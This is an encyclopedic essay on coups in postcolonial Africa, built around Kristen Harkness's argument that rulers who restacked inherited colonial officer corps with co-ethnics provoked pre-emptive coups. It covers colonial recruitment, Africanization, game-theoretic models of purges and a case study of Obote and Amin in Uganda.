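# Coups triggered by African leaders restacking inherited colonial armies

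## The armies African rulers inherited at independence

In the first decades after independence, African rulers who tried to replace the officers of an inherited colonial army with men of their own ethnic group often provoked a coup by the officers they meant to remove. In *When Soldiers Rebel*, the political scientist Kristen Harkness traces much of the continent's postcolonial instability to this practice. Countries whose rulers tried it had roughly four times as many coup attempts as countries whose rulers did not.

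An army's officer corps is its commissioned officers, from lieutenants up to generals, who have the authority to order troops to move. Below them are non-commissioned officers, such as sergeants, and then enlisted soldiers. A coup attempt is an illegal, open effort by soldiers or other insiders to seize executive power, whether or not it succeeds. Around 1960, as many British, French and Belgian colonies in Africa became independent, few people expected many coup attempts. The armies were small, and most had taken no part in the struggle for independence. But by 1966, military action had brought down eleven African heads of state in three years, according to Roger Murray in New Left Review.

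*Ethnicity and Army Recruitment in Colonial Plural Societies* (Adekson, 1979) finds that every state south of the Sahara with an army had inherited it from a colonial power, except Ethiopia and Liberia. *The Barrel of a Gun* (First, 1970) stresses how little changed at independence. The new states took over the same units that had kept order in the colonies, along with their organisation, their foreign advisers and, for some years, many of their European officers.

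### Whom the colonial powers recruited

Europeans commanded the colonial armies and Africans filled the ranks. In British Africa the forces were tiny for the territory they covered. Two battalions of the West African Frontier Force, which Britain founded in 1897, had to control about 300,000 square miles, and between the world wars all the British-run units on the continent held about 19,000 Africans. Their usual work was putting down tax revolts, strikes and, later, nationalist demonstrations. Commanders therefore needed soldiers who would act against other inhabitants of the same colony, and this need shaped recruitment more than foreign enemies did.

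The British brought their method of recruiting from India. Officers of the Indian army believed that certain "martial races", such as the Sikhs, had a natural gift for fighting, and that educated men from the towns made poor soldiers and were likely to be nationalists. Most of the British officers who served in Africa in the early days had been in India first. Frederick Lugard, who wanted the West African Frontier Force to be a crack corps, had gained his military experience there. The British also brought the convention that officers should come from one group of peoples and ordinary soldiers from another.

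Under Lugard and his successors, recruiters preferred groups that had a warlike reputation but were also politically weak: poor, remote from the towns, and with few other openings for young men. When the two criteria conflicted, they put political weakness first. British officers respected the Ashanti of the Gold Coast (now Ghana) for having fought the British repeatedly, most recently in 1900, but the administration kept them out of the army. Even after it relaxed the bar, the Ashanti supplied under 10 percent of the colony's recruits in the Second World War, though they made up about 20 percent of its population, according to *Ethnicity and the Myth of the Military in African Development* (Enloe 1973).

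Recruiters across British Africa had the same preference. In Kenya they recruited the Kamba and the Kalenjin and avoided the Kikuyu, whom they thought politically dangerous. By 1957 the Kamba made up 41 percent of the African soldiers and around 11 percent of the population. In Uganda recruiters took northerners, especially the Acholi, and excluded the Baganda, the powerful people of the south. Northern peoples supplied 80 percent of Ghana's non-commissioned officers until 1961 and, by the mid-1960s, about 70 percent of Nigeria's service troops. Enloe adds that the army offered small groups with few schools wages and some protection against larger neighbours, so enlisting did not imply fondness for the empire.

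The British recruited by ethnic group less systematically than some accounts suggest. Ejiogu's *Colonial Army Recruitment Patterns and Post-Colonial Military Coups d'État in Africa* describes a deliberate British effort to admit only designated groups in the Niger basin. In *Martial Identities in Colonial Nigeria (c. 1900–1960)*, British opinion followed the supply of volunteers. Early in the century, officers classed both the Hausa of the north and the Yoruba of the south-west as martial. After the Yoruba found better prospects and stopped enlisting, and the Igbo of the south-east also proved unwilling, the British concluded that southerners in general lacked martial qualities. The army acquired a northern character in both accounts, but in the second the doctrine of martial peoples was partly an excuse made up afterwards.

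The Force Publique, the army of the Belgian Congo, sought out supposedly martial peoples, but its instructions required every platoon to contain men from at least four ethnic groups. Belgian commanders hoped that soldiers with so little in common would find it hard to organise a mutiny.

France recruited Africans to fight its own wars. It introduced compulsory service in 1912 and took some 200,000 men by the end of the First World War, compared with about 30,000 West Africans in the British forces. French commanders grouped African soldiers in regular units of the French army, regardless of their home colony, and sent them wherever France was fighting, including Indochina and Algeria. National armies in the French colonies therefore took shape only around independence. Their first senior officers were men like Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin), who had joined the French army in 1931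 and spent five years fighting for it in Indochina.

### Africanization

Africanization was the replacement of European officers by Africans. It started late and, in most colonies, had not got far when independence came.

Ghana became independent in March 1957. The previous December its army had 212 officers, 184 of them British and 28 Ghanaian, according to *The Development of the Air Force Officer Corps in Ghana*. The civil service had moved much faster, going from 89 senior Ghanaian officials in 1946 to 1,581 in 1957. Nigeria's army had a higher proportion of African officers than Ghana's. According to *Soldier and State in Africa* (1967), William Gutteridge counted 81 Africans among about 300 officers in January 1961, three months after independence, none of them above the rank of lieutenant-colonel. Kenya commissioned its first eight African officers only in July 1961, less than two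 and a half years before the British left.

The Congo was the extreme case. *To Maintain a Racial Hierarchy?* (Leloup 2015) explains that until the eve of independence a black soldier could rise no higher than sergeant major. By First's count, only three men held that rank when Belgian rule ended on 30 June 1960. On 4 July soldiers at two camps signed a petition for African officers, and AfricaMuseum's *The Congo Crisis* dates the mutiny to the next day. The Belgian commander, General Janssens, had helped provoke it by telling his men that "after independence = before independence". Mixing ethnic groups within platoons did nothing to prevent the mutiny, since Congolese soldiers of every group shared the grievance.

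Sudan shows that a colonial government could commission local officers faster when it wanted to. A crash programme begun in 1953 commissioned 300 to 400 junior officers, many of them straight from secondary school, and by independence in 1956 the whole officer corps was Sudanese. A fully national officer corps did not guarantee civilian rule, however, and generals took power in November 1958.

The late start also meant that as European officers left from the top, the few Africans who already held commissions rose quickly into senior posts. Whichever group had supplied them stood to command the army for years, and it was not always the group that filled the ranks. In Nigeria and Ghana, Enloe notes, the ordinary soldiers came mostly from northern peoples with little schooling, while the first African officers were more likely to come from Christian groups near the coast. In Kenya the officers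 resembled the ranks because the British promoted experienced soldiers. Of the first 81 African officers, 31 were Kamba and 7 were Kikuyu. Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu who was about to lead the country, was already asking before independence for an army that reflected the population.

### Stacking and restacking

Ethnic stacking means favouring members of the ruler's own ethnic group (co-ethnics) when recruiting, promoting or posting soldiers, to secure their loyalty to the ruler. Restacking is the harder task of replacing an army's existing officers with members of a different group, usually the new ruler's own.

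Harkness argues that African leaders learned from colonial governments to treat ethnicity as a test of loyalty. British governors wanted soldiers from peoples with little political weight, who had most to lose from a nationalist victory. The nationalists who then won elections tended to come from larger or better-organised groups, often ones that recruiters had avoided, and they wanted soldiers tied to themselves. The ethnic makeup that had made an army seem reliable to the British could therefore make it look like a threat to the new government.

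The size of the threat depended on who the officers were. Harkness's cross-national coding sorts the officer corps at independence into two classes. An officer corps is matched if the ruler's own ethnic group dominated it, or if it did not yet exist; every other case is unmatched. A missing officer corps counts as matched because the ruler can appoint co-ethnics without taking anyone's job. The unmatched class includes both officer corps controlled by a rival group and those in which no group dominated, though officers in the two cases would have had different reasons to worry about the new ruler.

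A ruler can restack an army in two ways. The first is to change the existing officer corps from within, by giving members of the ruler's own ethnic group most of the places at the military academy, promoting them ahead of their seniors, and purging the rest, which means dismissing, arresting, transferring or killing officers thought disloyal. Without a purge, this method is slow, because new officers start as lieutenants, and in Britain's East African forces an officer normally needed about thirteen years to reach major. For most of that time, the old group would keep the colonels' and generals' posts.

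The alternative is to build a parallel force and then disarm the army. The ruler recruits co-ethnics into a presidential guard, paramilitary police or similar body outside the army's chain of command, equips it, and waits until it is strong enough to take the regular soldiers' weapons or break up their units. At first, this force looks just like a counterweight, a separate armed force that a ruler keeps to oppose a coup. Many rulers want only a counterweight, so officers cannot easily tell whether a new guard is also meant to disarm the army.

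In practice, rulers mixed the two methods. Harkness recounts that in Uganda, Milton Obote purged Baganda soldiers in 1966 and replaced them with fellow northerners, and he also raised a paramilitary unit from his home district. Kenyatta created a new air force and paramilitary units with Kikuyu recruits to offset the regular army, then began filling the army's own officer corps with Kikuyu.

### Why officers matter more than the ranks

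Restacking mainly concerns officers because officers lead most coups. The best-known counts by rank come from Jong-A-Pin and Yu's *Do Coup Leaders Matter?* (2010), which identifies the leaders of coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2007. In 358 attempts, the leader was a soldier of known rank. Senior officers (brigadier-generals and above) led 166 of these, middle-ranking officers (majors to colonels) led 140, junior officers (lieutenants and captains) led 44, sergeants and sergeant-majors led 8, and enlisted soldiers led none.

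About half of all the attempts succeeded, and higher rank generally improved a leader's chances. A general can give orders to several units at once, with a fair chance that their commanders will obey, while a captain commands perhaps a hundred men and must persuade everyone else. Sergeants did better than their rank would predict, but eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

These figures cover the whole world, so they cannot show the balance of ranks in Africa. A further 93 attempts had civilian, royal or unidentified leaders. Ordinary soldiers could have led a few of the 53 attempts with unidentified leaders, most of which failed. News reports, one of the main sources, may also name the general who took office afterwards when younger men planned the coup. Still, *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) finds a similar pattern in a newer dataset of 474 coups between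 1950 and 2020. Senior officers are the largest group of leaders, middle and lower ranks account for a substantial share, and civilians lead only a small number.

Enloe objected early that scholars' interest in coups had made them neglect ordinary soldiers, who make up most of any army. The complaint is fair about the study of armies, but ordinary soldiers who rebelled on their own tended to mutiny over pay and promotion, as in the Congo in 1960. Such a mutiny can shake a government without being an attempt to replace it. In January 1964 mutinies spread from Tanganyika to Uganda and Kenya. Soldiers at Lanet barracks in Kenya demanded higher pay, faster Africanization and the removal of British officers, but none of the African officers joined them.

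## Why replacing officers can provoke a coup

Harkness argues that restacking leads to coups because officers whom a ruler plans to replace still command troops. In a year they may be civilians or prisoners, so they have a reason to act before they are removed. The soldiers who mutinied at Lanet, by contrast, expected to stay in the army and wanted better terms.

### From exclusion to a coup trap

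The sequence begins when a ruler dismisses several commanders from one region, fills an academy class with members of his own ethnic group, or recruits a guard in his home district. Officers from other groups take this as a sign that they have no future in the army. They may reach this conclusion even if the ruler has announced nothing, and they may be wrong.

Officers facing replacement then consider what they would lose. A commission brought a salary and access to patronage, meaning the jobs, money and favours that officeholders pass down to followers in exchange for loyalty. Harkness lists political, social and emotional costs as well as economic ones. Officers from a group that had long dominated the army could also fear revenge once they had handed over their weapons.

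Harkness argues that the danger comes from officers who are still in the army but expect to lose their places, since they have a strong motive and can still reach troops, money and contacts. People already shut out of the army may be bitter, but they lack the means to resist, such as armoured cars. Officers with secure careers have little reason to turn on the government. Some of the threatened officers strike early because, each month they wait, the ruler's new men take over more of the posts from which a coup could start.

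A purge, or the rumour of one, can explain why officers rebelled in a particular month. A decades-old grievance cannot, because ethnic inequality is common and changes slowly, yet the studies that Harkness cites find the start of a violent conflict in under 1 percent of group-years (one ethnic group observed for one year). Harkness builds on work by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, who found that groups that had recently lost power were the most likely to start civil wars, and attributed this to the shock of demotion. Harkness argues that officers may rebel before the demotion, while they still can.

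The last step is retaliation. Officers who have just seized power expect the ousted group to attempt a counter-coup, so they purge it, which gives its remaining officers the same reason to strike. A failed coup can have a similar effect, because the ruler now has evidence of disloyalty and speeds up the purge. A series of coups and counter-coups in which each makes the next more likely is called a coup trap, and in principle a false rumour could start one.

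### The commitment problem

Ruler and officers can struggle to reach a bargain even though a coup is dangerous for everyone involved. The ruler could promise to let the old officers serve out their careers, or to retire them on good pay. But by then the officers will have no troops, and a ruler who no longer fears them can keep the money and give the posts to supporters. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which one side cannot make a believable promise because everyone can see that it will later benefit from breaking it. An honest ruler has much the same difficulty, since officers cannot easily tell an honest ruler from a dishonest one and a successor may not keep the bargain.

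Officers also have a commitment problem, because they keep their weapons even after swearing loyalty. *The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) describes African regimes in which several factions jointly control the army and police. No faction can be sure that the others won't use their forces to seize power, so each tries to protect itself first.

In a model by Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, soldiers block a transition to democracy because the incoming government will not need a well-paid army for repression and cannot credibly promise to leave it unreformed. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, doubt that governments are this helpless. They argue that no government can disband an army overnight, so the threat of a coup continues and gives the government a reason to keep paying the soldiers. That is a good answer where the officers stay in place, but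 it fails for restacking, because while the threat lasts the ruler is building the force that will end it.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that officers value a successful coup at +1 and a failed one at −1. The penalty for failure is heavy because failed plotters and their families often face execution, according to the political scientist Nandita Balakrishnan, quoted in ADF's *Ethnic Stacking Fuels Coups* (2020).

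Suppose a successful coup is worth 1 to an officer and a failed one −1. If the chance of success is p, attempting a coup is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Today p is 0.5, so striking now is worth 0. Keeping a secure post is worth 0.2, so an officer who feels safe has no reason to strike. An officer who expects to be purged does, because accepting the purge quietly is worth −0.3, and waiting until after it to attempt a coup, when p has fallen to 0.2, is worth −0.6.

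Officers who have lost their commands will therefore not fight back, since −0.3 is better than −0.6. Because they know this in advance, they choose between a coup today and waiting to see whether the purge comes. If they put the chance of a purge at q, waiting is worth −0.3q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 − 0.5q. When q is above 0.4, this is less than 0, the value of a coup at even odds. Officers can thus attempt such a coup even if they think the ruler will probably leave them alone.

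Changing one figure at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Value of striking now | Officers strike if they put the chance of a purge above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 |
| The purge moves fast, and a coup's chance of success is already down to 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| The purge moves faster still, and the chance is down to 0.35 | −0.3 | They never strike |
| The ruler offers a pension worth 0.3, and officers give it an even chance of being paid | 0 | 0.57 |
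| The ruler offers the same pension, and officers fully believe it | 0 | They never strike |
| Officers expect the ruler to treat them as badly as he safely can after the purge (−0.6) | 0 | 0.25 |

The bottom row shows the commitment problem. Once a coup is worth only −0.6 to the officers, the ruler can leave them almost that badly off without provoking one. Officers who foresee this will attempt a coup on a much weaker suspicion.

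### Speed, secrecy and pensions

A purge protects the ruler only if it weakens officers before they can react, and dismissals rarely work that quickly. Sudduth (2016) points out in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dismissed officers keep their influence over supporters who still hold commands, while the newly appointed loyalists need time to take control. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country and least able to respond. The army refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours it had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. In Guinea-Bissau a year earlier, the chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, rebelled promptly after President Vieira dismissed him. Neither dispute was about ethnic restacking, so these cases support the general mechanism but do not test the role of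 ethnicity.

Killing large numbers of officers would take effect at once, but Sudduth notes that such purges are very rare and require a secret police already under the ruler's complete control. A ruler with that much power has usually already dealt with his rivals.

Secrecy helps a ruler by lowering officers' estimate of the chance of a purge. If they put it at 0.2, waiting is worth 0.1 and they stay in barracks, even when the ruler has already decided to purge them. In Milan Svolik's models of dictatorship, this kind of concealment is the ruler's main opportunity. Sudduth objects that other insiders usually see a purge happening, and that rulers often want them to. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of suspect officers in front of their colleagues, which warned everyone else against joining a losing side. Restacking a whole officer corps must be even harder to hide, since officers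 can read the promotion lists.

Concealment also harms rulers who want a new guard only as a counterweight, because officers cannot tell them from rulers who plan a purge. If half of all new guards are meant to disarm the army, officers who see one being formed put the chance of a purge at 0.5. In the example, that is high enough for them to attempt coups against both kinds of ruler.

A pension can remove officers' motive for a coup, but only to the extent that they trust it will be paid. Money paid in advance, or held where the ruler cannot reach it, should reassure them more than a larger sum that depends on his goodwill. He could also leave the old officers in command of some armed units as a guarantee, but that would undo part of the purge.

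Sudduth models the comparison between officers' present and future strength as a two-period game. A coup would succeed with probability p₁ now, and with probability p₂ later if there is no purge. A purge of intensity c cuts the later probability to p₂/(1 + c). Officers tolerate the purge as long as it leaves them no weaker later than they are today, which means c can be no greater than p₂/p₁ − 1. If p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ would have been 0.5, the ruler can raise c to 1.5, which keeps the later probability at 0.2. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, officers will not tolerate any purge. The purge must also save the ruler more in later concessions to the officers than the ruler loses by carrying it out. Sudduth therefore predicts that rulers purge when officers are temporarily weak, for example just after a coup, and hold back when the threat is greatest.

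Both sides in this model have full information, so the ruler never purges hard enough to provoke a coup. Since real purges have provoked coups, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as rulers misjudging the officers' strength, as Sharif seems to have done, or officers misreading the ruler's plans.

### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers accept these risks because few of them can do without an army. The guardianship dilemma is that an army strong enough to defeat rebels or invaders is also strong enough to remove the ruler, while one too weak to remove the ruler may be too weak to defeat anyone else. In a model by Timothy Besley and James Robinson, rulers who cannot commit to paying a high enough wage keep the army smaller than they need. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin suggest that a ruler may prefer a less able deputy, because an able one can tell when the enemy is weak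 and betrayal is safe. Rulers can also respond to the dilemma by ethnic stacking, choosing guardians who benefit from the present order and would gain least by overturning it.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that the dilemma is weaker than it looks. In their model, a general's group receives a benefit b, between 0 and 1, from the existing order. A general who takes power receives 1, but must first beat the ruler's guards and then whatever rebels or foreign enemies were threatening the ruler. If s is the chance of beating the guards and w the chance of beating the outside enemy, a coup is worthwhile only when w(s − b) is greater than the cost of attempting it. A serious enemy lowers w and so reduces the gain from a coup. On this reasoning, grave threats keep armies loyal, and the risk of a coup arises when the army knows better than the ruler how grave the threat is.

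Africa after independence looks like a difficult case for this argument. By Harkness's account, many rulers turned to co-ethnic officers because they faced pressing domestic threats and a worsening regional situation, yet coups followed. The condition for a coup points to a possible reason. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that s = 2/3, w = 0.2 and the cost of a coup is 0.1. A general with b = 0.3 stays loyal, because the gain from a coup is only about 0.07. If he learns that his group is about to lose everything, b falls to 0 and the gain rises to about 0.13, which exceeds the cost. McMahon and Slantchev do not model that situation. Their ruler chooses a general freely at the start, whereas a ruler who restacks an army has to remove the generals already there.

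Officers can also be disloyal by failing to defend the ruler. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may have little reason to protect the ruler from a popular uprising or a rebellion. If so, a ruler could want to restack even an army that shows no sign of plotting a coup.

### See-saw and attritional coups

The political scientist Donald Horowitz distinguished two patterns of ethnic coup. In a see-saw coup, officers from one group overthrow a government that a rival group dominates, and officers from the ousted group may later retake power. Attritional coups narrow a regime that began as a coalition of several groups, removing one group after another until a single group, or part of one, holds the important commands.

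Both patterns can produce a coup trap, but different people have reason to fear each. Where two blocs alternate, every officer knows which side he will be on after the next coup. Under attrition, the partners in one purge become the targets of another, so each round gives the remaining officers reason to raise their estimate of q. Obote's Uganda seems to fit the attrition pattern. Harkness recounts that within a few years of purging the Baganda, Obote had decided to narrow the officer corps further, to the Langi and Acholi, which gave his army commander Idi Amin, a northerner from neither group, reason to strike first.

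Roessler's data on Africa fit this pattern. Rulers there were significantly more likely to exclude the people who had helped them to power than to exclude other groups in the government.

### Trading coup risk for civil-war risk

Former allies whom a ruler excludes from government often come back as rebels. Roessler argues that rulers knowingly accept this higher risk of civil war to reduce the risk of a coup. A rival inside the government can reach the presidential palace with little warning, whereas one outside has to raise an army first.

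To test this, Roessler combined the Ethnic Power Relations data set, which records which ethnic groups have a share in national government, with new data on the ethnicity of coup plotters and rebels in Africa. In the first three years after a purge, a ruler's former co-conspirators and their co-ethnics were sixteen times more likely to rebel than while they were at the top of the regime. Such conflicts are so rare that a ruler who expected a coup within months may still have found this risk tolerable. But a weak state governs much of its territory through the leaders of ethnic networks, so excluding one of those networks also deprives it of information and local allies that it would need to fight a rebellion.

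*Trading Coups for Civil War* (Powell, 2014) presents evidence that efforts to prevent coups generally increase the risk of civil war. But including rivals in government reduces the rewards for members of the ruling coalition, which gives them more reason to attempt a coup, according to a summary of Roessler's later book, *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, by PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute. According to a review of the book, it finds more power-sharing, fewer rebellions and a higher risk of coups where government and challengers can both mobilise real force.

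Harkness replies that exclusion may raise both risks, because groups in decline fight with whatever means they have. In support, Harkness cites Sudduth's finding that rulers at high risk of a coup often avoid purges for fear of provoking one.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. While a purge is under way, the officers being targeted still have troops and could attempt a coup. Once they have lost their commands, their main remaining option is rebellion. Harkness acknowledges that a ruler might accept both risks for a time in order to rule more safely later. Roessler's figures are better suited to the period after a purge, because they count a group as excluded only once it is out of the government. If officers overthrow the ruler before then, data of this kind may record a coup by an included group, which would make exclusion look safer than trying to exclude a group.

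### Class, pay and ambition

Many explanations of African coups give ethnicity a smaller role. Ruth First offered a general theory of power in newly independent states, in which political institutions break down easily and armed force then takes over. Others have pointed to economic decline, corrupt government or the professional character of armies. A sceptic can add that officers who want better pay, faster promotion or the presidency will recruit people they trust, often men from home, so the coup looks ethnic whatever its purpose. Shared ethnicity makes a conspiracy easier to organise, so the plotters' ethnicity is weak evidence of why they acted.

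Ambition can also motivate a coup in the worked example. If a coup's chance of success is above 0.6, it is worth more than +0.2, and officers will strike even when their posts are perfectly secure. Fear of a purge changes their decision only when the chance is between 0.35 and 0.6. To show that fear was the cause, a historian needs evidence that the plotters had recently learned of a threat to their own group, and preferably that officers of the same rank and pay from other groups stayed out. The plotters' public statements help less, because self-defence, the reason Amin gave in 1971, sounds better than ambition.

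Burundi's failed coup of 2015 shows how hard it is to separate a coup leader's motives. President Nkurunziza had recently dismissed the coup's leader, Major General Niyombare, as intelligence chief. According to Lawfare, he did so because Niyombare had privately advised him to obey the constitution and not seek a third term. Niyombare could have acted out of resentment at losing the post, constitutional principle, or a wish to rule.

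In Harkness's theory, the loss of salaries and patronage helps push officers towards a coup, so pay is less of a rival explanation than sceptics suggest. The theory is distinctive in claiming that officers stand to lose these benefits as members of a group. Even an officer with a good record and no personal quarrel with the ruler therefore has a reason to join the plot.

Early statistical studies disagreed about how ethnic diversity affects coups. Some found more coups in countries with many ethnic groups and one found the opposite, and results for countries with a single dominant group also conflicted. In *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance*, Lindemann (2011) blames the measures, because population shares don't show who commands the battalions. Lindemann instead compares the ethnic makeup of the army with that of the government, and expects few coups where both are balanced or both favour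 the same group. The risk should be high where they favour different groups, and also where both are split between the same two rivals. In a split regime, the side with less control of the government may attempt a "power-seeking" coup, or its opponents may stage a "preventive" one first.

Lindemann lacked the data on African armies for a statistical test, so compared only Zambia and Uganda to check whether the idea was plausible. The idea overlaps with Harkness's theory. Lindemann expects a ruler to be safer after turning a mismatched army into a matched one, while Harkness expects the greatest danger during the change, and both could be right. They disagree about a ruler who inherits a rival group's officers and keeps them. Lindemann would still expect a high risk of a coup, while Harkness would expect a much lower one.

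## Case studies: Uganda and Sierra Leone

In the 1960s, rulers in both Uganda and Sierra Leone changed the ethnic makeup of their officer corps, and coups followed within a few years. There is more evidence about motive for Uganda, where Idi Amin said he seized power in 1971 because of the threat of a purge, although he had much to gain from saying so. Sierra Leone had three coups in thirteen months, and fear of ethnic exclusion explains some of them much better than others.

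### Obote against Buganda

Uganda became independent in October 1962 with Milton Obote, a Langi from the north, as prime minister. His party governed in alliance with Kabaka Yekka, the party of the southern kingdom of Buganda, whose king, the Kabaka, became Uganda's ceremonial president. According to *The Uganda Military Coup of 1971* (Martin 1972), the alliance collapsed in 1964 over a referendum in two counties that the British had taken from the kingdom of Bunyoro and given to Buganda. Most voters chose to return to Bunyoro.

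Both sides then looked for support in the army. Lindemann recounts that the army commander, Shaban Opolot, had family ties with the Kabaka, while Obote relied on northern officers and above all on Opolot's deputy, Amin. In mid-1965 Obote took direct control of the Ministry of Defence. The Kabaka and Opolot responded by recruiting a secret army and posting officers and units loyal to Obote far from the centre. Officers in both camps therefore had several months' warning that their opponents wanted to sideline them.

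On 4 February 1966 Obote's opponents opened a parliamentary inquiry into claims that he and other northern leaders had received gold and ivory from rebels in the Congo. Africa Confidential's *How near to a coup?*, written during the crisis, affirmed that the rebels had brought gold and ivory out of the Congo and described unusually well-founded rumours of military action against members of the government. On 22 February Obote had five ministers arrested and took over all the powers of government. Harkness describes this as a response to a vote of no confidence, while Lindemann and Martin stress the inquiry and the charges of misconduct. In both accounts Obote was protecting his own position, and the ethnic purge came afterwards.

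When Baganda leaders protested, Obote purged the army's Baganda soldiers. On 20 May Buganda passed a motion telling the central government to leave Kampala, and on 23 May government forces attacked the Kabaka's palace. The Kabaka fled and later died in exile in London. According to *President Obote overthrown by Military Coup* (1971), a report in Keesing's Record of World Events, Amin led the attack. Martin writes that the first army unit failed and that the General Service Unit, the paramilitary force from Obote's home district, then fought the Kabaka's troops. Martin thinks this failure contributed to the army's later resentment of the General Service Unit.

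Baganda officers had an obvious motive for a coup in 1966 but attempted none, and Baganda resistance took the form of a short war over the palace. One reason is that the Baganda held few of the army's command posts. Lindemann puts their share that year at 9.4 percent, compared with 15.2 percent for the Acholi and 13.5 percent for the Langi, and northerners of all groups held just over half. These shares may already reflect the purge, but colonial recruiters had also kept the Baganda out of the army for decades.

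### Two northern factions

Obote's army was now northern, like his leadership. Shortly before the 1971 coup, Ruth First cited Uganda as an example of a government whose survival depended on an ethnic match with its army.

Uganda's northerners were divided by region. Obote's Langi and the neighbouring Acholi came from the centre of the north, while Amin was a Kakwa from West Nile, the north-western corner, whose other main peoples are the Lugbara, Madi and Alur. Lindemann finds that the Langi, the Acholi and the Iteso, who came from the east, held the key posts in the officer corps, but that West Nilers dominated the military police. In 1969 the Lugbara, Madi and Alur held about 42 percent of the military police command, and the Langi and Acholi held 22 percent. The percentages suggest only 36 posts in total, so a few appointments could have changed the balance.

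Amin and Obote each recruited for their own side. Amin recruited mainly in West Nile, and Obote filled the Special Forces and the General Service Unit with Langi. Because of the commitment problem, neither could convincingly promise to stop, and each new intake gave the other a reason to recruit faster.

Obote survived two attempts on his life, in 1969 and 1970. In January 1970, gunmen also killed Brigadier Pierino Okoya, who commanded the army's 2nd Brigade, and his wife at Gulu in the north. Harkness writes that Obote grew suspicious of Amin and decided to narrow the officer corps to the Langi and Acholi. In October 1970, Obote took command of the armed forces from Amin, leaving him in command of only the army, with Brigadier Suleiman Hussein as the new chief of staff beneath him. Obote also demoted some of Amin's closest associates. October 1970 is the best date for when West Nile officers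 learned that they were in danger, because demotions are public and the officers did not need a leaked plan to understand them.

Obote may have planned to go further and build a new army from members of the ruling party. His son, Jimmy Akena, described the plan to Lindemann, who believes that it alienated Amin's faction. But Akena's recollection, from a 2008 interview, is weak evidence of what West Nile officers knew in 1970.

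The Daily Monitor's *How the 1971 overthrow of President Obote was hatched* prints a document that would settle the matter if genuine. The document's unnamed writers fear that the Lugbara and Madi will unite against the government, and they want four Langi officers promoted quickly to take charge of the army. One of the four is called Oboma, but Keesing's mentions a Major Peter Oboma as an Acholi officer who appealed to other Acholi to cooperate with Amin after the coup. If he is the same man, the writers got the ethnicity of one of their own candidates wrong, which would be a strange mistake in a secret plan to promote officers by ethnicity.

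### The coup of January 1971 and the secret meeting

Obote went to Singapore in January 1971 for a meeting of Commonwealth leaders. Early on 25 January, troops under Amin seized the main installations in Kampala and Entebbe. They disarmed the members of the General Service Unit who resisted, and fighting broke out at Jinja, where Hussein was based. At 4.30 that afternoon the head of the police, Wilson Oryema, announced that the army and police controlled the country.

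The grievances broadcast that day were rising prices, rich men's privileges, poor relations with Kenya and Tanzania, and favouritism towards Obote's home region. Amin gave a more specific reason on 26 January. He said that the minister of internal affairs, Basil Bataringaya, had chaired a secret meeting of army, police and prison chiefs while Obote was abroad. According to Amin, they had decided that Langi and Acholi soldiers, who made up about 75 percent of the army, would take control of it and disarm everyone else, and had sent an official to Singapore to tell Obote. Amin said that a private soldier had told him of the plan on 24 January and that he had acted at once.

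Harkness repeats this as Amin's claim, but places Obote at the meeting. Keesing's, which Harkness cites for the story, has him in Singapore.

Obote told a different story in Dar es Salaam on 30 January. He said that he had learned in Singapore of a plot to kill him as he stepped off his aircraft, and that he had ordered the arrest of everyone seen at the plotters' meeting except Amin, whom his officers were to talk out of the plot. Lieutenant-Colonel David Oyite-Ojok, a Langi, was to carry out the orders. (Keesing's dates the news to 28 January, which must be an error, because Obote had reached Nairobi by the 25th.)

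Obote's and Amin's accounts mostly agree. In both, news travelled from Kampala to Singapore, and officers loyal to Obote prepared to move against colleagues they suspected. Obote had no reason to invent an order for arrests, since it supports Amin's claim that he acted in self-defence. Some of Amin's allies were therefore probably in real danger that week. Amin is the only source for the alleged plan to disarm every soldier who was not Langi or Acholi. Harkness's theory depends most on this claim, because such a plan would have threatened whole groups rather than a few suspects.

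Amin said that Oryema and the prisons commissioner, Fabian Okware, were among those at the meeting. Both supported him during the coup, and although they lost their old posts, they joined his cabinet on 2 February. They could have told Amin what happened at the meeting, or he could have given them cabinet posts in return for not contradicting him. Six days after they joined, the cabinet decided not to publish a dossier on the causes of the coup. This is a mild reason to doubt Amin's account, because evidence of a planned ethnic purge would have helped the government at a time when Tanzania, Somalia, Guinea and Zambia were opposing or denouncing it.

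The figure of 75 percent is also uncertain. In an army of about 5,700, it would leave only about 1,400 soldiers from all other groups. The Langi and Acholi held less than 30 percent of the army command in 1966, but their share of the ranks could have been far higher, and recruitment continued for four more years. Amin had reason to give a high number because it made the alleged plan look feasible and his own action look like a last resort.

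### Money, feuds and foreign powers

Several early writers thought that ethnicity was secondary. Michael Lofchie's *The Uganda Coup* (1972) treats the army as a kind of privileged economic class that overthrew Obote because his increasingly socialist policies threatened its income. Soldiers certainly had something to defend, since Ugandan army pay had nearly trebled after the 1964 mutiny, according to First. The theory would also explain why the army was suddenly on the same side as wealthy Baganda, whose kingdom it had helped to destroy in 1966.

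Chick (1972), in *Class Conflict and Military Intervention in Uganda*, objected that the army was not a single class. Amin was closer to his sergeants and ordinary soldiers than to his senior officers, most of whom were younger and better educated. A non-commissioned officer made the first broadcast after the takeover, and many men from the ranks soon got the jobs of officers killed or detained in the fighting. Amin's alliance with the Baganda was also weak. He offered a ceremonial burial for the Kabaka, but then declared on 1 February that Uganda would remain a republic.

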